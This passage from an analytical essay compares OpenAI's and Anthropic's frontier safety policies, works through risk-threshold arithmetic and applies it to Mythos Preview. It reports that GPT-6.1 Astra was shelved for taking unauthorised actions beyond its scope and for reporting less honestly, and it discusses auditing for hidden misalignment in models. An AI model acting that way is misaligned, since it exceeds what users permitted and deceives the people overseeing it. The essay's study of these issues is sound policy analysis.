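OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The monitoring may be worth that overhead, but OpenAI can't show that it is without estimating how much harm it prevents.

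### GPT-6.1 Astra and an undisclosed bar

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it at the end of September because of its behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify.

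Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI gave up a more persistent product, so the safety bar did constrain its decision.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell where that bar is. If the rule is that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one, it prevents a gradual decline in behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the last model was safe enough. It also compares incident rates rather than total incidents. Suppose two models each take a serious unauthorised action in one task out of 1,600, and customers give the newer one three times as many tasks because it needs less supervision. The newer model passes but causes three times as many incidents.

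OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to customers. It has also introduced safety cases. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Each review would be a natural place to compare a risk estimate with a threshold, because the same model could pass for internal use and fail for public release.

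The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic changed its approach more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 ended that unconditional commitment in February 2026.

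Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moved, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

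The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for its own safeguards, but these are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The report must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment.

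Anthropic must get an outside review of a report in only two cases. The first is when the report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review. A third party separately checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the risk was acceptable.

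In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) described Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words. Many concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It considered severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

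One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, which puts the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe by this route at 0.3% at most (0.01 × 0.3). Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which puts it at 2.25% at most (0.05 × 0.45). Both readings are reasonable, but with a limit of one percentage point, the first reader would accept the risk and the second might not.

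Numbers would also show which evidence matters most. Suppose there was a 20% chance that training produced hidden misalignment, and Anthropic's assessment then found none. If the assessment would detect 95% of such cases, the remaining chance is about 1.2%. If it would detect only half, the remaining chance is about 11%:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11

These figures are invented, but researchers can partly measure a detection rate by deliberately training misaligned models and asking auditors to find the problem. Anthropic plans to test its auditing methods in this sort of adversarial way. The results would be more informative than another verbal description of the risk, although deliberately misaligned models may be easier to catch than accidentally misaligned ones.

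According to the commentator Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors, but it isn't independent when the question is whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

### More risk assessment, fewer advance limits

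Critics object mainly to Anthropic's decision to give up its commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is built on flexibility. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin listed the change among his reasons for doubting what Anthropic stands for. He also objected that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

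Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including the delay of Mythos. Zvi accepts that they did, though he thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them. Amodei's reply is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes act cautiously without a rule, but the old commitment was meant for occasions when the company might not want to be cautious.

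*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper on risk thresholds, is more favourable. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and welcomes the transparency of the roadmaps and Risk Reports. But it notes that these rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

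The Risk Reports bring Anthropic closer to risk-based decisions because they assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together, whereas a capability threshold is based only on capabilities. But unlike a risk threshold, a Risk Report doesn't oblige anyone to act on its estimate. The chief executive can read that a risk is high, conclude that the benefits outweigh it, and proceed.

Anthropic's old policy never defined an "acceptable" level of risk, so Anthropic gave up less precision than its critics sometimes imply. But it did give up the obligation to stop. On balance, the policy has moved towards assessing risk and further away from limits set in advance.

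The thresholds that remain are also still changing. Anthropic has an unusually specific threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. That explanation is fair, but a threshold provides little protection if the company can redefine it as models approach it.

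OpenAI has also been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since Astra neared the Critical threshold. It has a practical reason to add a tier, because Critical is its highest and the EU Code of Practice requires a tier that its models have not yet reached. A tier based on estimated harm would help because a model would not reach it simply by being more capable.

### Mythos Preview under a binding risk threshold

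Suppose that before April 2026 a regulator had set a binding limit of $1 billion a year on the expected harm a release may add, compared with a world without such models. Suppose also that assessors already had the July estimate of $67.9 billion for public access to Mythos Preview, and that someone had validated it. Nobody has validated this estimate, so the dollar figures only illustrate the procedure.

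With an uncertainty margin of three, the highest acceptable estimate is a third of the limit, or $333 million. The assessors then compare release conditions.

| Release condition | Share of public exposure that remains | Added harm a year | Below $333 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion | No |
| Public access with filters (assumed effect) | 58% | $39.3 billion | No |
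| Trusted access (assumed effect) | 0.47% | $320 million | Yes, by 4% |
| Trusted access, after 300 false applications with none accepted | 1% | $679 million | No |
| Trusted access, after 1,000 false applications with none accepted | 0.3% | $204 million | Yes |

Trusted access passes in the third row only because of an assumed figure of 0.47%. If the regulator credits safeguards only for measured effects, Anthropic gets no credit for trusted access.

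The last two rows show how Anthropic could earn the credit. Auditors apply as customers under false identities and count how many are accepted. By the rule of three, 300 rejections with no acceptances show with 95% confidence that the vetting accepts fewer than 1% of such applicants. Getting below $333 million requires showing that it accepts fewer than 0.49%, which takes about 610 rejections with no acceptances. The test is only useful if the false applicants are as skilled as real criminals. Anthropic would earn further credit for monitoring only after auditors had tested it on accounts that had already passed the vetting, since those are the accounts it has to catch.

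Outside reviewers then make their own estimate. If they think public access would add $150 billion a year rather than $67.9 billion, trusted access at 0.3% would add $450 million and fail the $333 million limit. If the regulator uses the higher figure until the two teams resolve their disagreement, Anthropic can argue for months or pay for more tests. About 1,350 failed applications would bring even the reviewers' estimate below the limit. All of this has to happen before release. Under Anthropic's present policy, external reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the release decision.

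Once the model is in use, Anthropic compares its monitoring results with the estimate. Suppose criminals steal a legitimate customer's login and use Mythos Preview for several days. The auditors, who had tested false applications but not stolen accounts, now estimate that account theft raises the exposure by 0.4 percentage points to 0.7%, or $475 million a year. Anthropic would have to suspend or tighten access until better login protection lowered the figure again.

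With a risk threshold, Anthropic would still have withheld Mythos Preview from the public and eventually released it to vetted customers, much as it chose to do. The main difference is that it would have had to finish testing its vetting before giving any customer access. Until then, it could have used the model only internally, and even that would have required a separate estimate, because the $67.9 billion estimate covers attacks by criminals, not by the model itself.

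GPT-5.5, by contrast, would have failed. The July calculation gives about $33 billion a year for a model like it with filtered public access, which is 100 times the highest acceptable estimate. Even a model that never completed AISI's network would have failed by a wide margin, so this limit would probably have kept many earlier models off the market too. Either the public already tolerates a lot of extra cybercrime in return for these products, or the estimate is far too high. A regulator would have to find out which before making the limit binding.

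Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone if the regulator had instead limited the rise in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack to one percentage point. This would be true even with a margin of three, as long as the assessors used only average costs per attack. For this model, the wording of the limit matters more than any likely improvement in the estimate.

Better measurement could also allow a wider release under the original limit. Suppose that after two years the estimates have proved accurate enough for a margin of 1.5, so the highest acceptable estimate rises to $667 million. Auditors have also measured new filters and found that only 0.8% of the exposure remains under public access. The added harm is then

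$67.9 billion × 0.008 = $543 million

and Anthropic may sell Mythos Preview to the public with filters. The model's score on AISI's network hasn't changed, so a capability threshold would still call for extra safeguards, and someone would have to judge whether these were adequate. The filters would have to be very good. If they started from Astra's refusal rate, the other layers would have to stop about 90% of the harmful requests that the model let through.

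### When competitors' models are the baseline

The choice of baseline could make the threshold ineffective. The $67.9 billion estimate compares Mythos Preview with a world without such models. If GPT-5.5 were on sale to everyone without filters and assessors used it as the baseline, public access to Mythos Preview would add only about $9 billion, based on AISI's later results. Once Mythos Preview was itself part of the baseline, another equally capable model would add almost nothing and pass. So after one developer had exceeded the limit, every later developer with a similar model could comply.

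Total risk can rise even if models don't become more capable. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models that would together add $20 billion of harm a year without safeguards. Attackers use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. At first, all three companies' safeguards let through 1% of that harm, or $0.2 billion a year.

Company A then relaxes its safeguards to 5%, which raises the harm by $0.8 billion to $1 billion. The increase is within the limit of $1 billion. Its two competitors relax theirs to match, which adds no harm because the attackers have already moved to A. Company B next goes to 9%, and later company C goes to 13%, each adding another $0.8 billion. The total is now $2.6 billion, 13 times the starting figure, and each change passed because the assessors compared it with what was already on the market. If they had always compared against a world with no such models,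 B's change would have failed, because the total harm had reached $1.8 billion.

Anthropic's policy has some provisions against this kind of risk creep, though none of them caps the total risk. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must assess absolute risk and acknowledge when it is significant, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by what other developers are doing, it must also analyse their models and safeguards in the report and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons goes further and uses a fixed baseline, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

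The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. These apply to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of protection or wait until it can.

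In a close race, Anthropic may well have a rival near its own level and lack good evidence about that rival's safeguards. Neither commitment applies then, although the policy says the company would still strongly consider pausing. An outside body could supply that evidence by estimating every developer's risk against the same fixed baseline. This would also make it harder for a company to justify weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's.
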